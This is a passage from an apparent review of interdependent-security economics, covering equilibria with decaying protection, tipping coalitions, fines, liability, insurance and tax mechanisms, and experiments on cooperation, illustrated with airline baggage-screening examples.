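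Now write u = 1 + κx, so that p = 1/u and −p′ = κ/u². If everyone is at the same level, η is also 1/u, and 1 − η is (u − 1)/u. A steady equilibrium with some security therefore satisfies

(u − 1)/u³ = c(1/β − 1 + d)/κ

Decay affects only the cost of keeping a point of security, so it acts exactly like a higher price. With c = 0.01 and β = 0.75, losing a fifth of one's security each period has the same effect as raising the price to 0.016 without decay. Decay matters more to patient players, because paying in advance costs them little. At β = 0.95, the same decay is equivalent to a price of 0.048.

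The left-hand side starts at 0 when u = 1, rises to 4/27 at u = 1.5, which is level 10, and then falls. If the right-hand side is below 4/27, the equation has two solutions, a high equilibrium and a middle one. As in the rental game, zero security is always an equilibrium too. With c = 0.01, β = 0.75 and κ = 0.05:

| Share lost each period (d) | High equilibrium | Infection probability there | Middle equilibrium | Best common level |
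|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 44 | 53% | 1.7 | 78 |
| 0.2 | 26 | 68% | 3.4 | 54 |
| 0.4 | 12 | 86% | 8.4 | 40 |
| 0.5 | None | 100% (at level 0) | None | 35 |

(The first row is the limit as decay becomes very slow. With no decay at all, players who started above level 44 would simply stay there, since they can't sell points. The example also drops the simulations' ceiling of 50.)

The best common level of security is the one players would choose at half the price, because each player gets only half of the benefit of its own security.

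The high equilibrium disappears when the decay rate d passes about 0.41. The last equilibrium with any security is at level 10, and slightly faster decay takes everyone from there to 0. Between that point and a decay rate of about 0.92, players abandon security even though the group as a whole would do best to maintain it.

Spending on upkeep is a poor guide to how safe the players are. In the high equilibrium, as d rises from 0.2 to 0.3 to 0.4, their security falls from 26 to 19 to 12, while the amount they buy each period rises from 5.2 points to 5.8 and then falls to 4.8.

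The form of the decay also matters. If players lost a fixed number of points each period whatever their level, an extra point would last for ever, so decay wouldn't reduce its value. Players would have to replace the same number of points each period to maintain any level of security.

### Why the middle equilibrium moves the other way

In the table, the middle equilibrium rises from 1.7 to 8.4 as decay speeds up. Faster decay raises the cost of keeping a point, so benefit and cost can balance only where a point is worth more to each player. Below level 10, this happens when everyone's level is higher, because contacts become less dangerous faster than returns diminish. The rise therefore doesn't show that faster decay leads players to buy more.

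A real population wouldn't follow this path. Suppose everyone is at the middle equilibrium of 3.4 and d rises from 0.2 to 0.3. A point of security is now worth less than its upkeep, so players let their security run down to zero. Vives and Vravosinos report more generally that, in games with complementarities, an equilibrium that moves continuously in the "wrong" direction is unstable. If players start at any equilibrium from before the change and repeatedly choose best responses, they move in the expected direction or stay put.

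As in the rental game, a population reaches the high equilibrium only if it starts above the middle one. The middle equilibrium is 3.4 and the high one is 26 when d is 0.2, compared with 8.4 and 12 when d is 0.4.

A temporary rise in decay can therefore reduce security permanently. Suppose everyone's security level is 26, and d jumps from 0.2 to 0.45 because attackers start finding flaws faster. If players respond each period as though the others' current level will last, the level falls to 18, 15 and 13, stays near 10 for a while, and reaches 4.2 after eleven periods and 2.3 after twelve. If d returns to 0.2 after eleven periods, security recovers to 26, but if it returns after twelve, security falls to zero and stays there.

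### Players with little contact

Adlakha and Johari also let players differ in how much contact they have with others. They multiply a player's loss from contagion by a number m, which is 0.1 for low-contact players and 0.9 for high-contact players. The benefit of a little more security becomes

−p′(x)(1 − mη)

If η is 1, a point is worth nine times as much to a low-contact player as to a high-contact player at the same level, because contagion is much less likely to make the point useless.

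Adlakha and Johari again set both κ and the price to 0.05. When all players had high contact, average security was quite low. Replacing even a small share of them with low-contact players raised the average, and Adlakha and Johari argue that the low-contact players' investment encouraged the others to invest too. But their graph shows the average for both groups together, so part of the rise is the low-contact players' own security.

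In the worked example, security has cost c = 0.01 and decay d = 0.2, and everyone starts at level zero. If all players have high contact, nobody ever buys security. If 2% have low contact, those players go straight to level 38, which lowers η from 1 to 0.987. This drop is just enough to make a first purchase worthwhile for the high-contact players, and their purchases then encourage more. The high-contact players end up at about level 29 and the low-contact players at about level 40. A low-contact share slightly above 1% is enough to start this process.

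Adlakha and Johari conclude that slightly limiting interaction can make a network much more secure. Whether this works depends on the kind of protection. In La's 2015 model, where protection also stops attacks that come through other players, those with the most links buy it. Cutting their links would make them less exposed but also less willing to protect themselves.

### When choices are substitutes

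When choices are strategic substitutes, lowering the price for some players can have quite different effects from lowering it for everyone. In the example of two flats and complete protection, an owner will pay up to 280 if the neighbour is unprotected and up to 200 if the neighbour is protected. Suppose protection costs one owner 270 and the other 290, so only the first buys it. If a discount cuts the second owner's price to 190, the second buys protection and the first no longer does, so there is still only one protected flat.

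Nowrouzi, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *BRAID*, use a network game in which the same thing happens gradually. In its simplest version, player i's best effort is

eᵢ = 1/cᵢ − Σⱼ Xᵢⱼeⱼ

or zero if this is negative. Here cᵢ is the player's cost per unit of effort, and Xᵢⱼ measures how much player j's effort protects player i. A player therefore tops up what it gets from its neighbours until its total protection reaches 1/cᵢ.

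Suppose a hub is linked to three outer players, each link has a strength of 0.5, and the outer players' cost is 1:

| Hub's cost | Hub's effort | Each outer player's effort | Total effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.625 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 2.80 |
| 0.600 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 2.67 |

When the hub's cost falls, the hub invests more in protection, but the three outer players together cut back by more than the hub adds. Each outer player still has a total protection of 1, so it is as safe as before and gains only by spending less.

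With two players, the theory of complements still gives the direction of change. Vives and Vravosinos explain that the two choices become complements if one player's choice is measured as its lack of protection. A lower cost of protection for one player then raises that player's protection and lowers the other's, at least in the equilibria at either extreme. This doesn't generally work with three or more players, because at least two choices must be measured in the same direction, and those remain substitutes.

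### Results without complementarity

In *Mean Field Equilibrium*, Bar Light and Gabriel Weintraub assumed that a player is less likely to move up when the others' levels are higher, the reverse of Adlakha and Johari's assumption. They also assumed that a player is more likely to move up when its own level is higher. Under these and some further technical conditions, the game has only one equilibrium, and that equilibrium rises if a change in a parameter makes every player more likely to move up, whatever the others do.

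Light and Weintraub mainly apply their results to firms that invest in production capacity, which depreciates over time. They proved that equilibrium capacity falls when investment costs more and rises when firms are more patient. A higher cost discourages each firm from investing, but the fall in its rivals' capacity encourages it. Total capacity still can't rise, because each firm would then face both a higher cost and stronger competition, so it would invest less and total capacity would fall. They didn't prove a result for the depreciation rate. They also compare equilibria by a single quantity, such as average capacity, while Adlakha and Johari compare whole distributions.

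Security that also stops infections from contacts may satisfy neither set of assumptions, since safer neighbours can encourage weakly protected players to invest and discourage well-protected ones. *Computing and Learning Stationary Mean Field Equilibria with Low-Dimensional Interactions* (Light, 2025) gives a way to avoid this problem in games where the population affects a player through only one number. In the security game that number is η, or equivalently 1 − η, the probability that a contact is harmless.

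Each assumed value of 1 − η determines a single player's best strategy, the long-run distribution of security levels under that strategy, and the value of 1 − η that results. If a lower price makes this distribution safer for every assumed value, then the lowest and highest equilibrium values of 1 − η both rise or stay the same. The proof requires that the best strategy and the long-run distribution be unique for each assumed value, and that the resulting value vary continuously with the assumed one. The result holds whether players respond to a safer population by buying more security or less.

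The same method applies to decay in the worked example. For any given η, a player aims for u = √[κ(1 − η)/k], where k is the cost of keeping a point for one period. If this formula gives a value below 1, the player aims for zero security. Faster decay raises k and lowers the target, so neither the lowest nor the highest equilibrium can rise.

The same steps work for security that also stops infections from contacts. The condition for a common level becomes

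(u + 2)(u − 1)/u⁴ = c(1/β − 1 + d)/κ

With the same numbers as before, the equilibrium is 62 without decay, 45 when d is 0.2, 35 when it is 0.4 and 31 when it is 0.5. Decay still lowers security, but security doesn't collapse at 0.41, because careless neighbours no longer make a player's own protection useless.

Games of this kind also need a different method of calculation, because repeated best responses can overshoot and oscillate forever. Light gives an example with only two states where this happens from nearly every starting point. His method instead searches directly for the one number by repeatedly halving an interval that contains an equilibrium.

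### Learning how a network responds

When every player in a network has its own cost and links, a single number can't represent the effect of all the other players. An analyst who wants to know which player to subsidise may have to solve the game again for every cost and every link. Nowrouzi and colleagues trained a neural network, BRAID, to do this faster. It predicts each player's equilibrium effort from the players' costs and the strengths of their links. BRAID repeats one learned step in which each player combines information from its neighbours and updates its own state, much as players in the game keep adjusting to one another.

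Besides the simple version above, they used one in which each extra unit of effort costs more than the last, and one in which neighbours' efforts substitute less perfectly for a player's own. For each version and each network size, from 3 to 200 players, they generated 10,000 random games, solved them by repeated best responses, and held out 1,500 for testing. The typical error in predicted effort was below 0.5% in the first two versions and below 2% in the third.

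A model can predict efforts well and still get the effect of a change wrong, so Nowrouzi and colleagues moved each cost or link strength up and down by 0.01 and compared the response BRAID predicted with the true one. The error was 2% to 7% for changes in cost and mostly 11% to 17% for changes in link strength, though it reached 19% to 31% for links in the hardest setting. In that setting, a prediction took 3 to 5 milliseconds on a graphics processor, compared with 110 to 130 milliseconds for repeated best responses on an ordinary processor. With both on an ordinary processor, BRAID was 5.5 to 34 times as fast, with the smallest speedup on the largest network tested, which had 100 players.

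In the simplest version, the comparison with repeated best responses favors BRAID. If every player makes some effort, the equilibrium solves one set of linear equations, and inverting a single matrix gives its exact response to every cost. A neural network can help more in the other two versions, where the equations are not linear.

Nowrouzi and colleagues say that almost no player in the training games makes zero effort, which they need because responses can change abruptly at zero. But in the simplest version, with links in the middle of the stated range, about three players in ten should make no effort. Neighbours supply about 0.7 units of protection on average, and a player with the highest cost, 2, wants only 0.5 in total.

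Nowrouzi and colleagues replaced any game their solver couldn't solve with a new random one. This left only games the solver could handle, although they say it avoids a bias towards easy games. In their checks, each remaining game also appeared to have only one equilibrium, so the training wouldn't prepare the model for a sudden collapse like the one at d = 0.41 in the worked example.

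## Getting out of a low-security equilibrium: tipping, fines, liability and insurance

When screening costs 185, a one-time intervention is enough to move the two airlines from the equilibrium in which neither screens to the one in which both do. At 210 the game is a prisoner's dilemma, and the airlines would stop screening as soon as outside help ended, so keeping them screening requires a lasting change in what they pay.

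### Tipping

Getting a few players to invest in security is sometimes enough to move everyone out of a low-security equilibrium. Kunreuther and Heal define a critical coalition as a group whose investment makes every player outside it want to invest too. Such a group can exist only if choices are strategic complements, because with substitutes each new investor gives the others less reason to invest.

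Suppose three players with p = 0.2 and L = 1,000 can buy partial protection. If player 1 is unprotected, it passes a loss to each of the others with probability 0.1. For players 2 and 3 that probability is only 0.02. Protection costs player 1 210 and each of the others 185. A player's cost threshold is 200 multiplied by its chance of escaping contagion:

| Who else invests | Player 1's threshold (cost 210) | Player 2's threshold (cost 185) |
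|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 192.1 | 176.4 |
| Player 3 only | 196 | 180 |
| Player 1 only | – | 196 |
| Both of the others | 200 | 200 |

Player 3 is in the same position as player 2. At first nobody invests. If somebody pays player 1 to invest, the thresholds of players 2 and 3 rise to 196 and both invest. If somebody pays player 2 instead, player 3's threshold rises only to 180 and player 1's to 196, so neither invests.

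Player 1 needs a payment of 17.9 to invest when nobody else does. The group's total cost then falls from 820 to 580. Players 2 and 3 save 109 each, so they could afford to pay player 1 themselves. Kunreuther and Heal point out the same possibility in their example with three airlines.

The payment can fall to 10 once the others have invested, but it must continue because player 1's threshold never rises above 200. Without it, player 1 would stop investing, the other two thresholds would fall to 180, and players 2 and 3 would stop investing too. If protection cost player 1 only 195, a single payment of 3 would be enough.

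Players may also follow one at a time, which Kunreuther and Heal call cascading. If player 3's cost were 198, it wouldn't invest when only player 1 had, but it would once player 2 had also invested. (Kunreuther and Heal's illustration gets the order wrong, since the airline with a cost of 85 should move before the one with a cost of 95.) Heal and Kunreuther's *Social Reinforcement* later extended tipping and cascading to all games in which players' actions reinforce one another.

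When the players are alike, it takes more of them to tip the rest. With ten identical airlines and a screening cost of 185, three have to start screening before the other seven want to. If the cost is 195, seven have to start first.

### Is the smallest coalition the cheapest?

Kunreuther and Heal proved that the smallest critical coalition consists of the players whose neglect does the most harm to others. They also concluded that paying this coalition to invest costs less than paying any other critical coalition, a claim they repeat in *Modeling Interdependent Risks* (Heal and Kunreuther, 2007). The payment needed to persuade a player to invest is its cost of protection minus its threshold when nobody else invests.

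The results require that everybody investing and nobody investing both be equilibria, which isn't true in the example above. Each player's neglect must harm all the others equally, whether or not they have invested, and the ranking of players by the harm they do mustn't depend on who is already investing. A second disaster must also do less damage than the first, as in the baggage game.

Even under these conditions the smallest coalition needn't be the cheapest. The proof shows that no member of the cheapest coalition can be left out, but a different coalition might still have fewer members. Keep the same three players and change their costs to 199, 177 and 177. Player 1 is a critical coalition on its own, and persuading it costs 6.9. Players 2 and 3 together are also a critical coalition, and persuading them costs 0.6 each, or 1.2 in all. (In this example the harms to different players are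 only roughly equal. If contagion losses simply added up, the conditions would hold exactly and the two coalitions would cost 7 and 2.)

Starting a cascade costs even less. If player 2 alone receives 0.6 and invests, player 3's threshold rises to 180, so it invests too. That raises player 1's threshold to 200, and player 1 also invests. Player 2 isn't a critical coalition, because player 1 invests only after player 3 does. This is a reason for anyone with a small budget to look for players who are already close to investing, as well as those who do the most harm.

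Kunreuther and Heal compare tipping with the standard remedy, a Pigouvian subsidy, which pays each player the value of its protection to others. In the first example, the subsidy would total 217 (157 for player 1 and 30 for each of the others), compared with 17.9 for tipping. Both methods lead to the same protection, so the difference matters only to whoever provides the money.

### Fines and subsidies

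A government that can't tell which players are influential can charge everyone who goes without protection. If none of the n airlines screens, each one's threshold is p[L − X(n, 0)], where X(n, 0) is the expected loss from the others' bags. A fine F for not screening has to exceed the gap between the cost and this threshold:

F > c − p[L − X(n, 0)]

An airline gains least from screening when no other airline screens, so a fine that makes screening worthwhile in that case makes it worthwhile whatever the others do. With ten airlines and the usual numbers, that gain is 180.9, so the fine has to exceed c − 180.9, where c is the cost of screening. The minimum is 14.1 if screening costs 195 and 29.1 if it costs 210. Kunreuther and Heal misprint 180.9 as 80.9, which makes the fine 100 too high.

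A subsidy of the same size as the fine has the same effect on an airline's choice. If screening costs each airline 195, the subsidy totals 141 for the ten airlines, whereas no airline has to pay a fine that works. The government could also promise to pay 15 to any airline that screens while another doesn't. Screening then becomes the best choice for all ten, so the government never has to pay.

If screening costs each airline 195, the government can drop the fine once everybody screens, because each airline will then pay up to 200 voluntarily. If it costs 210, a fine of more than 10 has to stay in force. If it costs more than 276.5, which is each airline's expected cost when nobody screens, a fine would make the airlines worse off. The government therefore needs a reasonable estimate of the risks before it sets a fine.

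Kunreuther and Heal recommend legally requiring airlines to screen when the cost lies between the two thresholds, because this solves the coordination problem. A requirement would also make the airlines better off at costs between 200 and 276.5. They need it more in that range, because reassurance about one another's plans wouldn't get them to screen, but it would also be harder to enforce, because each airline would gain by quietly ignoring it.

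A regulator could also require every node to keep its probability of infection within a limit Γ. In the virus game of Omic and colleagues, where infected computers recover and can catch the virus again, if every node is exactly at the limit, a node with d neighbours needs a recovery rate of d(1 − Γ), so nodes with more neighbours need higher recovery rates. Laszka and colleagues call this arrangement very fair, but they warn that a node that breaks the rule forces the others to spend more than planned.

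Penalties for being infected, rather than for not investing, work badly in large groups when security depends on everyone's average effort. Suppose an undefended attack costs each of ten players 200 on average, and one player's full effort saves that player only 20. If full effort costs 100, the expected penalty for being infected has to reach 800 before a player will invest fully. With 100 players, it has to reach 9,800. A subsidy would have to cover 80 of that 100 with ten players and 98 with 100 players. Laszka and colleagues report the same pattern in simulations by Jens Grossklags and colleagues, where penalties had to grow with the network and subsidies for security products had little effect until the products were free.

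### Liability

A court could make an airline pay for any damage its bags do to other airlines. Kunreuther and Heal state that each airline would then screen whenever c < (p + q)L, where (p + q)L is 300 in the two-airline example. Screening by both is efficient only when c is at most 280, so their threshold is slightly too high.

The figure of 300 is right if the partner screens, because an airline that doesn't screen then bears 200 for its own planes and 100 for its partner's. If the partner doesn't screen either, the airline bears 200 + 80, assuming that it owes nothing for a plane that the partner's own bag would have destroyed anyway. If screening costs less than 280, each airline therefore screens whatever the other does, which is the best outcome. Between 280 and 300 there are two equilibria, and in one of them both airlines screen even though they would be better off if neither did.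 If screening costs 290, for example, each pays 290 instead of bearing 280. Liability also leads firms to invest too much in a model by Hulisi Ogut and colleagues, which Laszka and colleagues describe.

The larger difficulty is proving which airline was responsible. Kunreuther and Heal note that experts took many months to work out which bag had destroyed flight 103 and where it had come from. If courts could identify the responsible airline only one time in four, an airline's expected bill for the planes of a partner that screens would fall from 100 to 25, and airlines would stop screening if it cost 225. The law may not impose this liability at all. Kunreuther and Heal cite a New York ruling that a person who carelessly starts a fire owes damages to the owner of the first building but not to the owners of buildings the fire spreads to.

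Liability works best when one player is clearly the right one to take precautions. In the earlier example of ten players whose security depends on their total effort, the player with the lowest cost bought 2.3 units of protection when 4.6 would have been best for the group. If it had to compensate the other nine for their losses, it would buy 4.6. Varian warns that if the compensation is too generous, the others may want to be harmed.

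In a weakest-link game every player has to make an effort, and full compensation removes the victim's reason to do so. Varian's solution is a negligence rule, under which the regulator sets a level of due care in advance and only a player who falls short of it is liable. If that level is the best one for the group, each player does best to meet it. The rule also avoids the wasteful screening at 290, because a well-informed regulator wouldn't require airlines to screen at that price.

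### Insurance

Risk-based premiums do not strengthen an airline's incentive to screen when each airline has its own insurer, because an ordinary policy covers the customer's own losses, whoever caused them. If neither airline screens, each insurer expects to pay 280. If one airline starts screening, its insurer's expected payments fall by 180, so the insurer will cut the premium by at most 180. If the partner already screens, the largest cut is 200. These are the same thresholds the airlines had without insurance. The insurer has no reason to reward an airline for protecting its partner, because the partner's insurer gets that benefit.

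If both airlines screened, a single insurer covering them would see its expected payments fall from 560 to zero. It could therefore offer each a discount of up to 280, which is the highest cost at which screening is still efficient. Kunreuther and Heal mention a discount of only pL, or 200. But the arrangement works only if the airlines stay insured. If screening costs 210 and the other airline screens, an airline that cares only about average cost would do better to cancel its policy, stop screening and bear an expected loss of 200. The insurer therefore needs compulsory insurance, or customers who dislike risk enough to stay.

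Insurance can also make matters worse through moral hazard, the tendency of people to take less care when somebody else bears the loss. Suppose screening costs 150, so that uninsured airlines would screen regardless of what their partners did, and insurers can't see who screens. If the policy covers more than a sixth of the loss, it becomes an equilibrium for neither airline to screen. If it covers more than a quarter, that is the only equilibrium.

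A later review, *Modeling and Pricing Cyber Insurance* (2022), reports that in most models insurance against computer attacks doesn't encourage firms to protect themselves, and that firms may buy it in place of protection. It suggests that regulators may need to use fines and rebates, compulsory insurance or minimum levels of security. In Ogut and colleagues' model, as Laszka and colleagues describe it, firms spend less on security as the insurance market matures and cover gets cheaper.

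*Cyber-Insurance in Internet Security* (2012) offers a partial answer for a single insurer that can't observe its customers' precautions. The insurer sets higher deductibles, the part of a loss that the customer pays, for users with many connections. In the model, these users free-ride on their neighbours' protection, and a higher deductible gives them more to lose. The paper leaves competition between insurers to later work, and a customer with a high deductible might well prefer a rival's policy.

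Firms could also insure one another by pooling their losses. La reports that pooling can correct overinvestment but not underinvestment. For example, if the ten households on the street share the cost of every burglary, each bears 100 a year with or without an alarm, so nobody pays 90 for an alarm that only sends the burglar next door. If the two airlines share their losses equally, each gets half of the total saving from its own screening, and its thresholds fall from 180–200 to 130–150. Pooling would help if an airline's bags endangered its partner's planes more than its own. La also reports that a specialist company that runs security for many firms can take account of the effects those firms have on each other.

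### Taxes that players accept voluntarily

A more ambitious approach is to design payments between players that lead to the best outcome even if the regulator doesn't know anyone's costs. In Naghizadeh and Liu's 2013 mechanism, each player proposes a set of prices and how much protection everyone should have. The regulator adopts the average of the proposed amounts. It bases each player's tax on other players' proposed prices, plus a charge for disagreeing with the next player about the amounts. In equilibrium all the proposals agree, and each player pays for the others' protection at a rate that reflects how much that player would gain from a little more of it. Every equilibrium gives the best outcome, and the taxes add up to zero. Naghizadeh and Liu leave open how players would reach an equilibrium.

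They also realised that a player might do better by staying out. Their numerical illustration doesn't work, since the player outside would have to make a negative effort, but the example of ten players with total effort shows the same thing. Each has an expected loss of 1,000 × e^(−X), where X is total effort, and any of them can buy protection at 100 per unit. Under the mechanism, each player's share of the protection cost plus expected loss comes to 56. If one player leaves, the best plan for the other nine is to buy 4.5 units instead of 4.6. The player who left pays nothing and has an expected loss of 11.

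Naghizadeh and Liu (2015), in *A Tale of Two Mechanisms*, compare this approach, which they call the Externality mechanism, with the Pivotal mechanism. The Pivotal mechanism charges each player for the cost its participation imposes on the others, or pays it for the benefit. It always makes joining worthwhile, but it may need outside money:

| | Cost to each player | Outside money needed | Cost to a player who leaves |
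|---|---|---|---|
| Externality mechanism | 56 | 0 | 11 |
| Pivotal mechanism | 10.5 | 455 | 11 |

No other tax could do much better in this game. All ten players will join willingly only if each bears a cost of no more than about 11, so together they can cover at most 111. Even the best outcome costs 561, so somebody outside the group has to contribute about 450.

Naghizadeh and Liu proved that no system of taxes can guarantee the best outcome, a balanced budget and voluntary participation in every security game. In one counterexample, a hub's protection helps all the outer players. With four outer players and the same loss function and price, the shortfall is at least 61. Their other counterexample, a smoothed version of the weakest-link game, is less persuasive. With identical players and a true weakest link, the best equilibrium needs no taxes, and the closer the smoothed version comes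 to a true weakest link, the more players it takes for the guarantee to fail.

All three aims are compatible in some games, particularly when players depend mainly on each other's effort. Suppose there are three players, and a unit of effort protects each of the others twice as much as it protects the player who makes it. With the same loss function and price, each player bears 169 under the Externality mechanism. If one player leaves and the other two stop investing, the one who left has to protect itself and bears 522. In another equilibrium, the other two keep investing and the player who left bears only 27. Whether players join therefore depends on what they expect to happen if they don't. Naghizadeh and Liu suggest that, in a repeated game, the others could punish a player who left by choosing the equilibrium that is worse for that player.

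Firms can also share security costs by agreement. Gopalakrishnan and Sankaranarayanan (2022), in *Cooperative Security Against Interdependent Risks*, studied networks such as the food suppliers behind the European horse-meat scandal of 2013. Each firm can clean up its own operations and inspect what arrives from each partner. If firms can't see one another's costs and precautions, a firm outside the agreement can't count on its partners, so every firm gains by joining. If this information is public, an outsider can see that its partners are safe and skip the inspections, so there may be no way to share the costs that keeps every firm in the agreement.

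Agreements between direct partners are easier to arrange than agreements across a whole network. Gopalakrishnan and Sankaranarayanan designed a scheme for sharing costs through such pairwise agreements. When all firms have the same costs, the scheme can fail if the network contains a tightly connected cluster of firms.

### Refusing unprotected partners

Naghizadeh and Liu say their impossibility result arises because outsiders still benefit from everyone else's security. An industry can change this by refusing to deal with outsiders. Kunreuther and Heal suggest that IATA, the airlines' trade association, could require its members to screen bags and let them refuse transfers from any airline that didn't. They point out that IATA already let members refuse tickets issued by airlines outside its fare agreements.

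If screening costs 210, a partner's threat to refuse transfer passengers from an airline that doesn't screen works if the airline earns more from those passengers than the 10 it would save by not screening. The threat is believable if the partner earns less than 100 from the same passengers, because 100 is the expected loss from their unscreened bags. Large airlines that depend on one another for passengers may therefore find it hard to carry out such a threat.

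Airlines that exchange bags every day can also punish an airline that stops screening by stopping their own. Suppose each screens until the other stops, and then never screens again. If screening costs 210, an airline that stops saves 10 once and loses 70 in every later round. Screening is then worthwhile as long as the airline values the next round at least one eighth as much as the present one. If screening costs 270, an airline that stops saves 70 once and loses 10 in every later round, and the fraction rises to seven eighths.

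Each of these arrangements requires the airlines to know who screens. Laszka and colleagues describe Rainer Böhme's analysis of when security audits help. If there are two equilibria, auditing one airline may be enough, because proof that it screens gives the other a reason to start. In a prisoner's dilemma, the other airline would learn from the same proof only that it can safely go without screening, so audits help only if both airlines submit to them.

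## What experiments and field data show

Researchers can have volunteers play a small version of the game with chosen probabilities and prices, which lets them test responses to risks they can't vary in real life, such as the chance of a bomb on an aeroplane. Some of these experiments are based on the baggage game and others on vaccination. Field studies mostly estimate instead how much one person's precautions are worth to everyone else.

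### Do players reach an equilibrium?

Hess, Holt and Smith (2007), in *Coordination of strategic responses to security threats*, studied a game in which everyone investing and nobody investing are both equilibria. Coordination failures were pervasive when players chose simultaneously. Players did better when they could choose when to move, presumably because early investors reassured the others. They also invested together more often when their own investment could stop the largest single threat they faced. This fits the baggage game, in which a partner's failure to invest matters less when less of the danger comes from the partner.

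Shafran (2010), in *Interdependent security experiments*, had 95 students play a similar game for 15 rounds in groups of seven or five. In the basic version, each of seven players started a round with 30 cents and could lose 24. Without protection, the chance of a loss was 40%, minus 2 percentage points for every other player who bought protection. Protection cost 4 cents and lowered the chance to 38%, minus 5 points for every other buyer. It therefore reduced a player's expected loss by about half a cent if no one else in the group had it and by 4.8 cents if everyone else did. The players' choices were much stronger complements than in the two-airline example, where the thresholds were 180 and 200.

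Shafran also tested two subsidies. One halved the price of protection for all seven players. The other treated two players as already protected and left the remaining five to decide.

| Version | Other buyers needed before buying pays | Share of choices to buy |
|---|---|---|
| Full price | 5 of 6 | 37% |
| Half price for all | 3 of 6 | 63% |
| Two players protected free | 3 of 4 | 43% |

Groups reached one of the two equilibria in only about 3% of rounds, and they didn't move towards either one over time. Players buying at random with the frequencies in the table would have reached an equilibrium in about 5% of rounds. At half price, a player could expect nearly four of the six others to buy, which made buying the better choice, yet players chose not to buy more than a third of the time. With four other buyers, though, going without protection cost a player an average of only 1.4 cents a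 round.

The third version is a modest test of tipping. Two protected players are too few to make the rest want to buy, so the theory predicted only that the others would need less reassurance. Purchases by the other five rose by about 6 percentage points, which could be a chance difference between groups. Counting the two players who got free protection, there were about 52 protected players per dollar of subsidy in this version and 50 in the half-price version, so neither subsidy was clearly better value.

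Some players may have been struggling with the arithmetic. Ten of the groups then played a game with the same expected payoffs but with free protection and higher probabilities of loss, so players only had to pick the option with the lower chance of a loss. They reached an equilibrium in 10% of rounds, and in 4% when they returned to the original game. Shafran also found that players were no more likely to buy protection after a round in which buying would have been the best response to the others' choices. That counts against the idea that others' neglect discourages people through a calculation of thresholds, at least for stakes of a few cents.

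### What uncertainty does to cooperation

When protection is more expensive, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. *Bayesian analysis of deterministic and stochastic prisoner's dilemma games* (Kunreuther, Silvasi and colleagues, 2009) compared two forms of this dilemma with 520 people, most of them undergraduates. Pairs played ten rounds together before changing partners. Protection cost 12 talers, a laboratory currency worth 10 US cents each.

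In the first form of the game, losses were certain. Each player lost 10 talers if one of them went without protection and 16 if both did. Protection cost 12 talers, so going without was always cheaper: 10 talers instead of 12 if the partner was protected, and 16 instead of 22 if not. In the second form, an unprotected player suffered a loss L only with probability p, and the loss always spread to the partner. The researchers chose L to keep average losses roughly the same as in the first form. At p = 0.4, for example, L was 25.

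Players invested 57% of the time when losses were certain. When losses were uncertain, they invested 31% of the time if they learned what their partner had done, and 35% if they saw only whether they had suffered a loss. A selfish player who cares only about average payoffs would never invest in any of these games, so people cooperated more than the theory predicts but much less than would have been best for them.

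Investment also rose with the probability of a loss, from 26% at p = 0.2 to 31% at 0.4 and 41% at 0.6. Kunreuther and colleagues had expected this, because people tend to take precautions after a loss. But the incentive not to invest was also weaker at p = 0.6. The loss in that game was 19 talers, so a player who didn't invest when their partner did saved only 0.6 talers on average, compared with 2 in the other two games. This may account for some of the extra investment.

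Players were more likely to invest if their partner had just done so. Their odds of investing were 3.9 times as high when losses were certain, and 2.4 times as high when losses were uncertain and they could see the partner's choice. The mechanism in the baggage game can't be strategic complementarity, though the pattern resembles it. At p = 0.4, protection cost 12 talers and was worth 10 beside a protected partner and 6 beside an unprotected one, so it was never worth buying for its own sake. The players were returning a favour to someone they would meet again next round. The effect disappeared when they had to infer the partner's choice from the pattern of losses. An airline that exchanges bags with dozens of others and can't see who screens them is closer to this case.

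In *Group Cooperation under Uncertainty*, Gong, Baron and Kunreuther asked whether groups behave like individuals, since most of the players in Kunreuther and Heal's examples are organisations. Their uncertain game is the two-airline game with p = 0.4, q = 0.2, L = 100 and c = 45. The thresholds are 40 and 32, and each player has an expected loss of 52 if neither invests. In the certain version, players paid the average costs. The 202 participants played alone or in teams of three that decided together, and they faced the same opponent throughout each set of ten rounds.

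| Share of choices to invest | Certain losses | Uncertain losses |
|---|---|---|
| Individuals | 78% | 22% |
| Teams of three | 32% | 52% |

Uncertainty made individuals much less cooperative but teams more cooperative. Recordings of the teams' discussions suggest why. When losses were certain, half of the teams had a member who worked out that not investing was always the better choice, and their teammates usually agreed. When losses were uncertain, only 17% did. Eleven of the 30 teams rejected at least one proposal not to invest, often because a member preferred the safer option. In a follow-up, *Why do groups cooperate more than individuals to reduce risks?*, Gong, Baron and Kunreuther found that team members worried more about risk because they expected to feel guilty, or to be blamed, if a loss followed.

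If this carries over to boards of directors, experiments on individuals make firms look more careless than they are. But the evidence is thin, because the 78% figure comes from 22 people and the incentives were tiny. Investing beside a protected opponent cost an individual 5 talers a round, or 10 cents. The researchers paid only about a fifth of the participants, and only for one of typically eight sets of ten rounds, so the expected cost of cooperating this way was about a quarter of a cent.

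Uncertainty also weakens punishment, which the previous section described as a way for airlines to get each other to cooperate. Xiao and Kunreuther (2012), in *Punishment and Cooperation in Stochastic Social Dilemmas*, found that a rule letting only cooperators punish non-cooperators was less effective when outcomes were uncertain. They suggest this was partly because players were less likely to punish under uncertainty.

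### Learning from losses that rarely happen

In Shafran's experiment, players without protection were about 9 percentage points more likely to buy it after a loss, although a player who knows the probabilities learns nothing from a loss. In the experiment by Kunreuther and colleagues, a loss raised an unprotected player's odds of investing in the next round by 39% to 67%, depending on what the player knew about the partner. Unprotected players who escaped a loss were less likely to start investing than those who suffered one, even when the partner had invested.

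Shafran extended this work in *Learning in games with risky payoffs* (2012), which covers both coordination games and prisoner's dilemmas. In every experiment, some participants learned from good or bad luck in earlier rounds as well as from expected payoffs. Luck had more influence when participants were also told what they would have earned from the other choice.

The probabilities in these games ranged from 0.08 to 0.6, so most players suffered losses fairly often. Real bombs and house fires are so rare that most people never learn from experiencing one. Plonsky, Ayoub and Roth (2025), in *Underweighting of rare events in strategic games*, tested what happens when a loss is both large and less common. One player chose between staying out, which left their score unchanged, and going in. If the player went in, the partner's choice led either to a certain loss of 5 points or to a lottery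 with a 90% chance of gaining 5 points and a 10% chance of losing 100. The lottery loses 5.5 points on average, so a player who is neutral or averse to risk should stay out whatever the partner does.

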